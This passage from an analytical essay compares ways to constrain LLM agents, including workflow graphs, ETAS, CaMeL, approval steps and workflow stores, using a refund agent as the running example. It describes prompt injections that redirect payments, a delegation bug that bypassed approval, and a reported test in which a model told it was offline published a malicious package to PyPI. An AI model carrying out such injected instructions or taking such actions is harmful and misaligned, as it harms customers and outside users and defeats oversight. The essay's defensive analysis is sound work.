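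*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a more general version of this approach, which enforces limits on delegated authority in the part of an agent loop that executes tool calls. The paper tests this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how many tasks an agent completes and how often attacks on it succeed. It reports that the protection lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

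A maximum on refunds doesn't predict how much the agent will pay out or show whether the refunds are right. An agent that paid $100 each to 200 customers who weren't owed refunds would still be within the maximum.

### What public workflows do with model output

Few designers of public workflows seem to require a person's approval before a model's actions take effect. Tang and colleagues looked for two protections, error handling and human approval, in their 6,003 n8n workflows.

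They found that 1,829 workflows (30%) used at least one of n8n's error-handling features. To see which of these could handle problems caused by a model, they followed the edges backwards from each feature to the first model step, tool or other error handler. If they reached a model step first, they counted the feature as linked to that model's output. They found such a link in 684 workflows (11% of the total).

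Most of the error-handling features were simple settings on a node. Of the 5,383 found, nearly half let the workflow continue or take another route after an error, and about a third retried the failed step. Only 2% were steps that deliberately stop the workflow with an error. These features don't help much when a model step finishes normally but returns the wrong order number, because n8n has no error to handle.

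To assess control, they followed the edges forward up to six steps from each model step and checked whether that step's output could reach a node that acts on an outside service.

| What the workflow's definition shows | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model output reaches an outside service through at least one logic or checking node | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Model output reaches an outside service without such a node | 1,592 | 26.5% |
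| No route from a model step to an outside service | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| At least one route includes human approval | 167 | 2.8% |
| No model step that the program could trace | 372 | 6.2% |

In 68% of workflows, model output could reach an outside service without a detected human approval step. Of the 4,268 workflows where model output could reach an outside service at all, 167 had such a step, or about one in 25.

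These figures somewhat overstate how dangerous the workflows are. Saving a row in a spreadsheet counts as acting on an outside service, and many such actions are harmless. The search for approval steps was also strict and could miss a person who acts outside the workflow, such as whoever sends the drafts that the Gmail workflow saves.

Other choices make the workflows look safer. A workflow went in the human-approval row if even one of its routes had approval. The "logic or checking node" in the first row might only convert text into another format. The workflows are public templates, many of them tutorials or demonstrations, so a company may well add approval before using one. A manual check of 200 workflows supported the program's classification.

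### ETAS: declaring effects in code

A programming language can require the list of effects that a canvas only suggests. ETAS, the language that Tan and colleagues propose, does this for agents. Their main example is an agent that suggests changes to a program, which a person has to approve. The same method would work for the refund agent:

1. The programmer declares each operation that affects the outside world, such as `Approval.request`, `Refund.small` and `Refund.large`.
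2. Every function lists the operations that it may pass on to whatever called it. If a function that lists only `Refund.small` tries to issue a large refund, the compiler rejects the program. Each agent also has a list of tools, and the program around the model refuses calls to any others.
3. The programmer writes rules about order. `Approval.request >> Refund.large` permits a large refund only after a request for approval.
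4. The compiler works out which sequences of operations the program could request and compares them with the rules.
5. When the program runs, the host (the software that carries out the operations) checks separately whether it may perform this particular operation with these particular values.

Write *a* for a request for approval and *r* for a large refund. The rule permits the empty sequence and any sequence that starts with *a*. If the program asks staff and then refunds only if they agree, it can produce the sequences *a* and *ar*, so the compiler accepts it. If somebody swaps the two operations, the program produces *ra*, and the compiler rejects it. If one branch produces *ar* and another *ra*, the compiler adds a monitor that stops the run when a refund comes too early. In general, the compiler tries to show that

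Pref(L(A)) ⊆ L(P)

where L(A) is the set of sequences the program might produce, L(P) is the set the rules permit, and Pref adds every unfinished beginning of a sequence, in case a run stops halfway.

The rule only requires the program to request approval before a large refund. It permits *arrr*, so one request could precede any number of large refunds, even if staff refused. The program needs an ordinary `if` to check the answer, and the host has to check that staff approved that particular refund. Without these checks, ETAS would accept a program that asks staff and ignores the answer, like a workflow with an "Ask staff" box whose output is never used.

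ETAS is more clearly useful when one agent hands work to another. Tan and colleagues cite a bug in the open-source agent Goose, which a maintainer acknowledged. The user's session required approval for sensitive tools, but when the agent delegated work to a second agent, the second one started in automatic mode and ran them without asking. In ETAS, the rules that apply to a function also apply to everything it calls, so delegating work doesn't remove the approval rule. A low-code workflow could have the same bug if its approval step were in the main workflow and a subworkflow had its own payment node.

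The evidence that ETAS works consists of proofs and small tests. In ten scripted scenarios with a coding agent, four runs finished normally and six stopped where they should have. In six short test programs, the compiler accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four with deliberate faults. Tan and colleagues wrote the programs themselves, so these results don't show how many mistakes ETAS would catch in a company's agents. The proofs assume that every outside action goes through a declared operation and that the host reports everything it does, which is close to assuming Berthold's fifth premise.

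The main drawback is that a company has to write its agents in a new language, which so far exists only as a prototype. The language might save some money, though. On 12 workflows that Tan and colleagues made up for the test, its compiler left out text the task didn't need, which cut the text sent to the model by about two thirds.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from untrusted data

A program can keep to its declared effects and still pay the wrong person, because the values it uses may come from an attacker. In a *prompt injection*, somebody hides an instruction in text that a model will read, such as a line in an email telling the agent to send a refund to another account. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, which limits what such an instruction can achieve. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

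1. A *privileged* model receives the user's request, which CaMeL assumes is trustworthy, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't read emails or documents from outside.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address.
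4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the plan is to read a chat channel, find Bob's email address there and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step, because the interpreter runs the plan as the privileged model wrote it. The attacker might get the quarantined model to return a false address for Bob, but the address would be labeled as coming from an untrusted source, so the policy can block the message.

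The refund agent shows why such policies are hard to write. The order number has to come from the customer's email, so a policy that rejected all untrusted values would block every refund. The shop could accept the order number from the email but require the amount and the card to come from its own database. An injected instruction might then cause a refund for the wrong order, but the money would go to the card used to pay for that order.

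CaMeL also complicates the distinction between workflows and script-writing agents. A model writes a new program for each request, but it chooses the steps before anything reads the untrusted text, so another program can check them first. Nikolaou and colleagues added such a check. Their tool translates the plan into a graph of states and tests rules such as

AG(large_refund ⇒ approval_requested)

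which means that on every path, whenever the agent makes a large refund, it has already requested approval. It can also test whether something must eventually happen, for example that the agent resolves or escalates every security ticket it opens. CaMeL's own policies can't easily express this, because they examine one tool call at a time.

In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, the added check caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that they expected CaMeL to miss, so the test shows that the two differ but not how much the difference matters in practice. The check can reject safe plans because it accounts for loop repetitions that might never occur. It also can't replace CaMeL's policies, some of which depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can read a shared file.

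### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL is very good at stopping attacks, but it also stops a lot of legitimate work. In *AgentSys* (2026), no AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 30% of the tasks without an attack. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it completed 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with its policies switched on. Both papers present rival systems, so there was little reason to tune CaMeL to do well.

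Other figures are higher. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test without attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks, and some failed because a small model planned poorly. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give 67%, but the reference they cite for it is to a different paper. The tests used different models and selections of tasks, so one can't average the results, but a company should expect a substantial share of tasks to fail unless it writes careful exceptions. *The LLMbda Calculus* quotes the builders of a similar system, who observed that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" and suggested asking the user in such cases.

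The separation also takes time and money. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it nearly tripled the text going into and out of the models on a typical AgentDojo task, compared with no defence. *AttriGuard* (2026), another rival, reports delays roughly 10 to 100 times as long as those of an unprotected agent. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's screen, the planning model accounted for most of the cost of the basic design because it had to write long plans covering every situation the agent might encounter.

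Somebody also has to maintain the policies, and Tallam and Miller point out that each tool has its own, so a company with hundreds of programming interfaces may end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They add that secrets can leak without breaking any policy. For example, if the secret is a number and a plan repeats a harmless request that many times, anyone who can see the access log can learn the number by counting the requests.

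### The platform is also code

All these limits depend on software that the reviewer probably hasn't read. In the low-code graph, n8n stores the credentials and evaluates the If node. Both n8n and Langflow have had severe security vulnerabilities. An attacker who took over the shop's n8n server might be able to use the payment credentials without running any node, and the canvas would look the same.

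A coded graph also relies on libraries and a server, so this isn't an argument for code in general. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* notes that securing the software that runs workflows doesn't make the workflows themselves correct. A correct workflow can also run on insecure software, which is another reason to put the daily refund limit in the payment service, where it would still apply if an attacker controlled n8n.

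### Dry runs, approval and reversal

In a *dry run*, the agent goes through its steps but the program doesn't carry out the side effects. The shop could run the agent on last month's emails with a payment node that only records each amount. Adding a dry run to a finished agent can be awkward. In a bug report that Tan and colleagues cite, a user of the coding assistant aider wanted to see a proposed change before applying it, but the option for showing changes also modified the files. When the dry-run option was also on, aider produced no change to look at. ETAS instead intercepts the write and keeps the request in the record, so the rules about order also apply in a dry run.

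The isolation also has to be real. Anthropic reported a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 was told it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left it with internet access. The model published a malicious package to the public Python Package Index, where it affected outside users.

Human approval works best when the request shows the exact action and the program then performs only that action. For a $140 refund, staff should see the amount, the order and the customer's email, and a later change to the amount should require a new approval. The workflow also has to handle requests that nobody answers. In one n8n template that Tang and colleagues examined, a model drafts content and a person decides by Slack or email whether to publish it. The workflow has separate branches for approval, rejection and no answer, and it sends unanswered requests to a manager.

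People who get too many approval requests begin to agree without reading them, which makes approval worthless. Tallam and Miller therefore suggest three levels: a basic check before the agent reads non-sensitive data, a quick confirmation before it changes the user's own files on the basis of untrusted data, and strong approval before it does anything irreversible or visible outside. The shop's $100 limit is a simple version of this, and it may need adjusting if staff get so many requests that they stop reading them.

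Some effects are easier to reverse than others. The shop can delete a draft but can't unsend an email. It can hold each refund for an hour so that staff have time to cancel it. To reverse changes to a database, it needs a copy of the old data that the agent can't reach. PocketOS had backups, but the token that could delete its data could also delete the backups.

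## What fixed workflows gain in control and lose in flexibility

Approval requests and backups limit the damage when an agent goes wrong. The shop also wants its agent to handle refunds the way the shop decided, even when nobody is watching. *Control* here includes setting and predicting an agent's behaviour as well as stopping and changing it. Fixing the order of steps helps much more with some of these than with others.

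### Setting, predicting, stopping and changing

In both refund graphs, staff approve a large refund before the payment goes out because the designer connected the nodes in that order. In the basic agent loop, the shop can only ask for that order in the prompt.

The graphs are also easier to predict, since every refund takes one of three paths. Suppose an agent loop instead makes six decisions per email, and the model makes each one in the usual way 95% of the time. If the decisions are independent, it makes all six in the usual way in 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of cases. Roughly one email in four therefore gets different treatment, which will sometimes be better.

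Stopping an agent depends less on the design, because the shop can pause any of the four builds or revoke its credentials. But the graphs make it easier to work out what to do next. If a run stops at the approval node, the payment hasn't happened yet, whereas with the loop somebody has to read the trace to find out whether it has.

Changing an agent's behaviour is easier in a graph than in a loop if the change fits the existing steps. Raising the $100 limit in the If node doesn't affect how the agent reads emails, whereas adding a sentence to the loop's prompt might change how the model handles the rest of the prompt. But if the shop starts offering exchanges, the designer has to add new nodes and branches to the graph, while the loop might need only a new tool and two more sentences in its prompt.

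### Emails the designer didn't expect

Suppose a customer writes that one of her two lamps arrived broken and that she would prefer a replacement. The refund graph can only refund the whole order or refuse, so it can't provide what she wants. The agent loop could ask a member of staff what to do, even though nobody wrote a rule for broken lamps.

How much this matters depends on how many emails are unusual. Let *u* be their share. Let *w* and *a* be the shares of ordinary emails that the workflow and the agent loop handle correctly, and let *b* be the share of unusual emails that the loop handles correctly. If the workflow gets every unusual email wrong, it still does better overall when

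w(1 − u) > a(1 − u) + bu

If *w* is 99%, *a* is 93% and *b* is 70%, the workflow does better as long as fewer than about 7.9% of emails are unusual, or at most 15 of the shop's 200 daily emails. These figures are invented, but they show how a fairly small number of unusual emails can cancel a workflow's advantage on routine emails.

A better workflow would pass unusual emails to staff. At five minutes each, 15 emails would take staff 75 minutes a day, which may be cheaper than sending wrong refunds. However, the workflow would need a model step to recognise unusual emails, and that step will miss some of them.

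### A test on travel plans

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed workflows with agents that choose their own steps. The researchers work at Alibaba and tested their own system, in which an expert's procedure becomes ordinary source code. The code determines every step and calls a model only for limited jobs. When planning a trip, for example, it removes restaurants the traveller has already visited and has the model choose from the rest.

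The main test used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents look up transport, hotels and restaurants and then write an itinerary. A plan passes if it meets the traveller's stated requests, such as a budget, and a set of common-sense rules, such as returning to the home city. The comparison systems included ReAct, an agent loop that alternates reasoning with tool calls, and ATLAS, a system from Google in which specialised agents search, plan and check. All used the model Claude Sonnet 4.

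| System | Plans meeting all common-sense rules | Plans meeting all requests | Plans meeting both | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 16.5% | 39.1% | 10.4% | 14.0 |
| ATLAS | 31.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% | Not given |
| Fixed code | 54.4% | 38.9% | 35.6% | 10.2 |

The fixed code did much better on common-sense rules, which the programmers knew in advance and could build in. It did slightly worse than ATLAS on the travellers' own requests, and nearly two thirds of its plans still failed. It took fewer steps than ReAct, but the number of steps varied about as much (±0.7 against ±0.8). The comparison doesn't include monetary costs.

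These figures should be read with caution. The paper reports a test of 1,000 tasks, but the fixed code's three percentages match 98, 70 and 64 out of 180, the size of TravelPlanner's separate validation set. They don't fit 1,000 tasks, even averaged over three runs. The percentages for ReAct and ATLAS fit 1,000 tasks but not 180, so the systems may have planned different trips. The paper also reports that the fixed code broke common-sense rules only 11 times, against 275 times for ATLAS. The count of 11 can't be right if 46% of the fixed code's plans broke at least one rule, because 180 plans would then contain at least 82 violations.

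Qiu and colleagues expected another objection, that their code simply contained more knowledge of the rules, so they put all 13 rules into the rivals' prompts and ran a further test on 100 tasks. The fixed code scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5 and ReAct 17.0. The score is supposed to be the average of the percentage of common-sense rules met and the percentage of requests met. By that formula, the main results would give about 71 for the fixed code and 64 for ATLAS, so it is hard to tell what this test measured.

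Still, enforcing a rule plausibly works better than stating it. A model can break a written instruction not to repeat a restaurant, but not if the code has already removed that restaurant from its options. The experiment didn't test an agent loop whose tools enforce the same rules, for instance with a booking tool that rejects repeated restaurants. The researchers gave the rival systems only written rules because they thought doing more would amount to rebuilding their own system inside the others. That is only partly true, since a strict booking tool leaves the order of steps to the model. Without this comparison, the experiment can't separate the benefit of fixed steps from the benefit of enforced rules.

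### Other models and other tasks

The advantage of fixed code might shrink if models get better at following rules. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ATLAS passed 35% of the travel tasks and the fixed code passed 40%, a much smaller gap than with Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-5.2, the fixed code passed 34% and the next-best system 16%, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test ATLAS with that model. These results don't show a clear trend, and all three models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

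Two further tests used simulated environments. On 134 household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, the fixed code succeeded in 97% and ReAct in 91%, though here the fixed code needed more steps (16.8 against 14.0). A third method, which could learn from failures over up to three attempts, reached 95.5%. On 30 science tasks, the fixed code solved 17 and ReAct 13. Both failed on several kinds of task that required discovery, such as those on plant growth and genetics. Qiu and colleagues conclude that fixed code helps more when people can define the procedure better beforehand, and that general-purpose agents suit open-ended problems better.

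### Two workflows in daily use

The same research describes two workflows that diagnose faults in live software. The before-and-after figures are a company's reports on its own systems, but they show where the control comes from.

One workflow investigates servers that have run out of memory. This involves copying the server's memory to a file, which briefly freezes the server, so engineers should first stop sending it users' requests. The copy went ahead without this precaution about six times a quarter until the engineers added a check that prevents it from starting while the server is handling requests. The number then fell to zero. Getting from an alert to a reviewed draft report took about 30 minutes when the diagnosis was done by hand and five with the workflow.

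The other workflow sorts crash reports from a phone app. The share of false alarms among its tickets fell from about 30% to 8%, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to two checks. If the workflow can't match a crash to a place in the source code, it passes the case to a person. If it can't find a change that might have caused the crash, it doesn't write a ticket. Without such a check, the model invented plausible causes.

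Each of these checks could also be built into a tool that an agent loop calls, like the $100 limit in the refund tool. The fixed order also means that a failure happens at a named step. For example, the designers had no procedure for one type of crash, so the workflow stops there and reports that none exists, and an engineer knows what to add. An agent loop might have found a way to diagnose the crash anyway, or might have made something up.

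Writing a workflow takes effort, though perhaps less than one would expect. The two diagnosis workflows have 332 and 290 lines of code. People wrote 53 workflows with help from a coding agent, and more than 90% of these passed a first test within five rounds of conversation. Some of the rest failed because the company's rules contradicted each other. Somebody has to resolve such a contradiction before a workflow can run, while an agent loop will run anyway and may resolve it differently each time.

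### Chase's squeeze

Building a workflow in code is one alternative to a canvas, and building no workflow at all is another. Harrison Chase (2025), in *Not Another Workflow Builder*, argues that visual builders will lose ground to both. He explains why LangChain never built a canvas, although users had asked for one from the beginning. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Visual builders are meant for people who don't program, but the average non-technical user still finds them hard.
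2. On complex tasks, the canvas soon becomes a tangle of nodes and edges. Tasks that need a lot of branching and parallel work are better done as workflows in code.
3. On simple tasks, an agent with a prompt and some tools is becoming reliable enough, and it should be easier to set up than a workflow.
4. Better models will extend what simple agents can do. They will also make code cheap to generate, so that more people can use it.

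That leaves visual workflows with tasks of medium complexity, a range that is shrinking from both ends. Chase accepts that they solve a real problem for many people today. He also says that predictability and autonomy matter only as ways to get reliably good results.

LangChain makes LangGraph for coded workflows and sells LangSmith, a platform for debugging agents, so Chase has as much interest in this conclusion as Berthold has in the opposite one. The experiments on large diagrams give some support to Chase's second premise. His fourth is weaker, because automatic generation makes visual workflows easier to build too. n8n's assistant already builds them from descriptions, which removes much of the difficulty for beginners. Reading a workflow may then be harder than building it, and Chase doesn't address whether a non-programmer could review generated code more easily than a generated diagram.

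Chase also sorts tasks only by complexity, so by his scheme the shop should use a no-code agent for its simple refund task. But the shop does this task 200 times a day, and each mistake costs money. It gains little from an agent that can approach every refund in a new way, and it may have to explain to an auditor why one customer got a refund and another didn't. This is the usual argument for fixed workflows in regulated and repetitive work, where a company may accept worse handling of odd cases in exchange for consistency. Coded workflows offer the same consistency, so the argument supports fixed steps more than it supports the low-code canvas.

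### What suppliers did

Chase was responding to OpenAI, which had just launched Agent Builder, a canvas for designing workflows. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) said one reason for the product was that developers need a clearer view of workflows as these become more complex. Ramp, a customer, said the canvas kept its product, legal and engineering staff "on the same page".

On 3 June 2026, eight months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close Agent Builder. OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* confirms that the product shut down on 30 November. The guide directs users to the Agents SDK, a library for building agents in code, or to Workspace Agents in ChatGPT, which people create by describing what they want. These are the two kinds of alternative that Chase describes as squeezing visual workflow builders.

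The second option, a workspace agent, can change how the workflow behaves as well as how it is written. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, these agents keep information from one session to the next, so the same request might be handled differently next month. OpenAI warns that workflows "with strong determinism at their core may not migrate faithfully" to them. If the shop pasted in its refund workflow, the new agent could end up asking staff about most large refunds but not all of them, so the shop would need to test for this.

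Flowise, one of the visual builders on which the APSIS researchers tested their checker, also closed. It stopped developing the software on 27 July and planned to archive the public code on 10 August. Flowise (2026) says in its notice that developers increasingly rely on coding agents for complex tasks, and that the rigid low-code approach "quickly hits the limit when it comes to complexity". Telnyx, a voice and messaging company, retired its visual tool on 3 July. Dillin says in *Telnyx Flow* that many customers now build automation in code instead of maintaining visual workflows.

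Other suppliers have kept workflows or added them. IDM's *Elastic adds workflow automation for AI agents* describes how Elastic, which sells search software, added rule-based workflows alongside its agent builder. Elastic wanted to combine a model's reasoning with predictable automation for companies that handle regulated data. Alteryx, a data company, now lets customers turn their existing rules and workflows into agents, according to TechTarget's *Latest Alteryx features aim to boost AI-powered automation*.

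These decisions are weak evidence about which agents are easier to inspect. A supplier may close a product because it earns too little, costs too much to support or distracts from other work. Flowise and Telnyx cite changes in how their customers build, and neither claims that customers had trouble reading their workflows. OpenAI gives no reason in its notice. The closures also don't show that people are abandoning fixed steps, because a workflow exported from Agent Builder as code can keep its steps in the same order. At most, they suggest that some developers no longer find a canvas convenient for building complex agents.

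Control depends on who runs the software. In the thread *Deprecation notice* (2026) on OpenAI's community forum, a developer who had used Agent Builder for several clients complained that running the replacement himself would make the work unprofitable. Flowise's users can at least copy its public code and continue without the company. Telnyx's customers couldn't do that, because their workflows stopped running on the closing date. Before choosing a tool, the shop should check whether it can export the refund workflow in a form that runs elsewhere.

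### Agents that choose from vetted workflows

Some designs try to keep the flexibility of an agent without letting it improvise every action. In *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026), Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose a shared collection of tested workflows. They argue that today's agents in effect give users improvised prototypes, written and run within seconds or minutes, even for jobs such as sending emails and moving money. Their alternative works as follows:

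1. The user's agent looks in the store for a workflow that fits the request.
2. If there is one, the agent fills in the details and runs it.
3. If there isn't, a team of software-engineering agents designs a new workflow, writes it, tests it and attacks it to find weaknesses. Human experts can review it before it enters the store.
4. Other users' agents can then use the same workflow, and reports of problems help to improve it.

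The main example is a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. An ordinary agent searches the inbox, where any message might contain a prompt injection. A system such as CaMeL would write a plan first, but if Bob's email linked to a document with the booking details, the plan might not allow the agent to open it. Designers with more time might instead add a "Book this Recommendation" button to emails that recommend a place on a trusted booking site. The user clicks the button on the right email, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. The model might still extract the wrong dates, but an attacker who fools the model that sorts the emails can do little more than make the button appear on the wrong one.

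Designing a workflow carefully costs more than improvising, so the proposal depends on spreading that cost over many uses. If a workflow cost $2,000 to build and test, each use would cost $2 over 1,000 requests but only 2 cents over 100,000. Reuse on that scale requires many people to want nearly the same thing. A workflow general enough for all of them is harder to test because it has to permit more.

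How much reviewers can inspect depends on how freely the agent may use the store. Geambasu and colleagues describe three versions. In the strictest, each request runs a single workflow, and the agent waits or refuses if none fits. Reviewers can read and test everything the workflow may do before anyone uses it. In the second, the agent runs several workflows in a row. Reviewers have examined each workflow but perhaps not the combination, so a mistake like the shop's mix-up of pounds and dollars could occur between two workflows that both passed their tests. In the third, if no workflow matches, the agent improvises, which is no easier to inspect than any other agent loop, while the store prepares a workflow for next time.

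Even in the strictest version, a model chooses the workflow. It might choose a well-tested refund workflow for an email about an exchange, and the tests wouldn't cover that mistake. Reviewers would therefore need a record of each choice as well as the workflows. An attacker might also publish a harmful workflow that looks like a trusted one. Geambasu and colleagues raise these problems and present the store as a vision. They haven't measured whether it would make agents more reliable or whether enough requests are alike to share workflows.

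### An outline filled with generated code

The store lets an agent choose among finished workflows. Skele-Code, a prototype from the bank JPMorgan Chase, has people draw the workflow and a model write the code inside it. Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Don't Vibe Code, Do Skele-Code*, designed it for people who know their work well but don't program. The shop's finance manager could use it like this:

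1. She draws a node for each step, connects the nodes, and describes each task in plain language, such as "check whether the refund is above $100".
2. A coding agent writes a Python script for each node. It sees that node's description, the neighbouring nodes and a description of the whole project, but not the rest of the workflow.
3. An ordinary program runs the scripts in the order that the graph sets. It doesn't ask a model what to do next.
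4. Each node reports its result in a sentence or two, and the manager can correct the description and generate the script again.

A workflow whose steps need no judgement can run without calling a model. The scripts stay the same for every customer, so reviewers don't have to check a new program for each email, as they do with the script-writing agent.

A reviewer can inspect the graph, the task descriptions, the JSON file that stores them, and one script per node, named after the node. Each script has separate functions for checking that the node is ready, doing the work and saving the result. Separating the descriptions from the scripts is sensible because the manager can check whether the tasks make sense and a programmer can check whether the scripts carry them out. But the manager can't confirm from the description that the script uses $100 and not $1,000. The sentence a node prints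 afterwards isn't independent evidence either, because the generated script also determines what it prints.

Skele-Code also has no branching nodes, so its graph doesn't show conditions the way n8n's canvas does. A node that tests the limit returns yes or no, and the script in each node after it determines whether that node runs. On the refund graph, one edge would lead from the test to the payment and another to the staff request, but the graph wouldn't show that only one of them should happen. To find out when the agent pays without approval, the manager would have to trust the descriptions or ask someone to read the code. The prototype doesn't support loops yet, and Gopalakrishnan lists better displays for loops and conditions as future work, along with a first measurement of costs and errors.

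When a script fails, the coding agent is allowed to repair it but not to rearrange the graph, so it can't fix a broken approval step by bypassing it. However, the repair can change what happens inside a node, so the payment script that runs may differ from the one a programmer approved. The shop could avoid this by turning off automatic repairs in the live agent, or by holding each repaired script until someone has read it.
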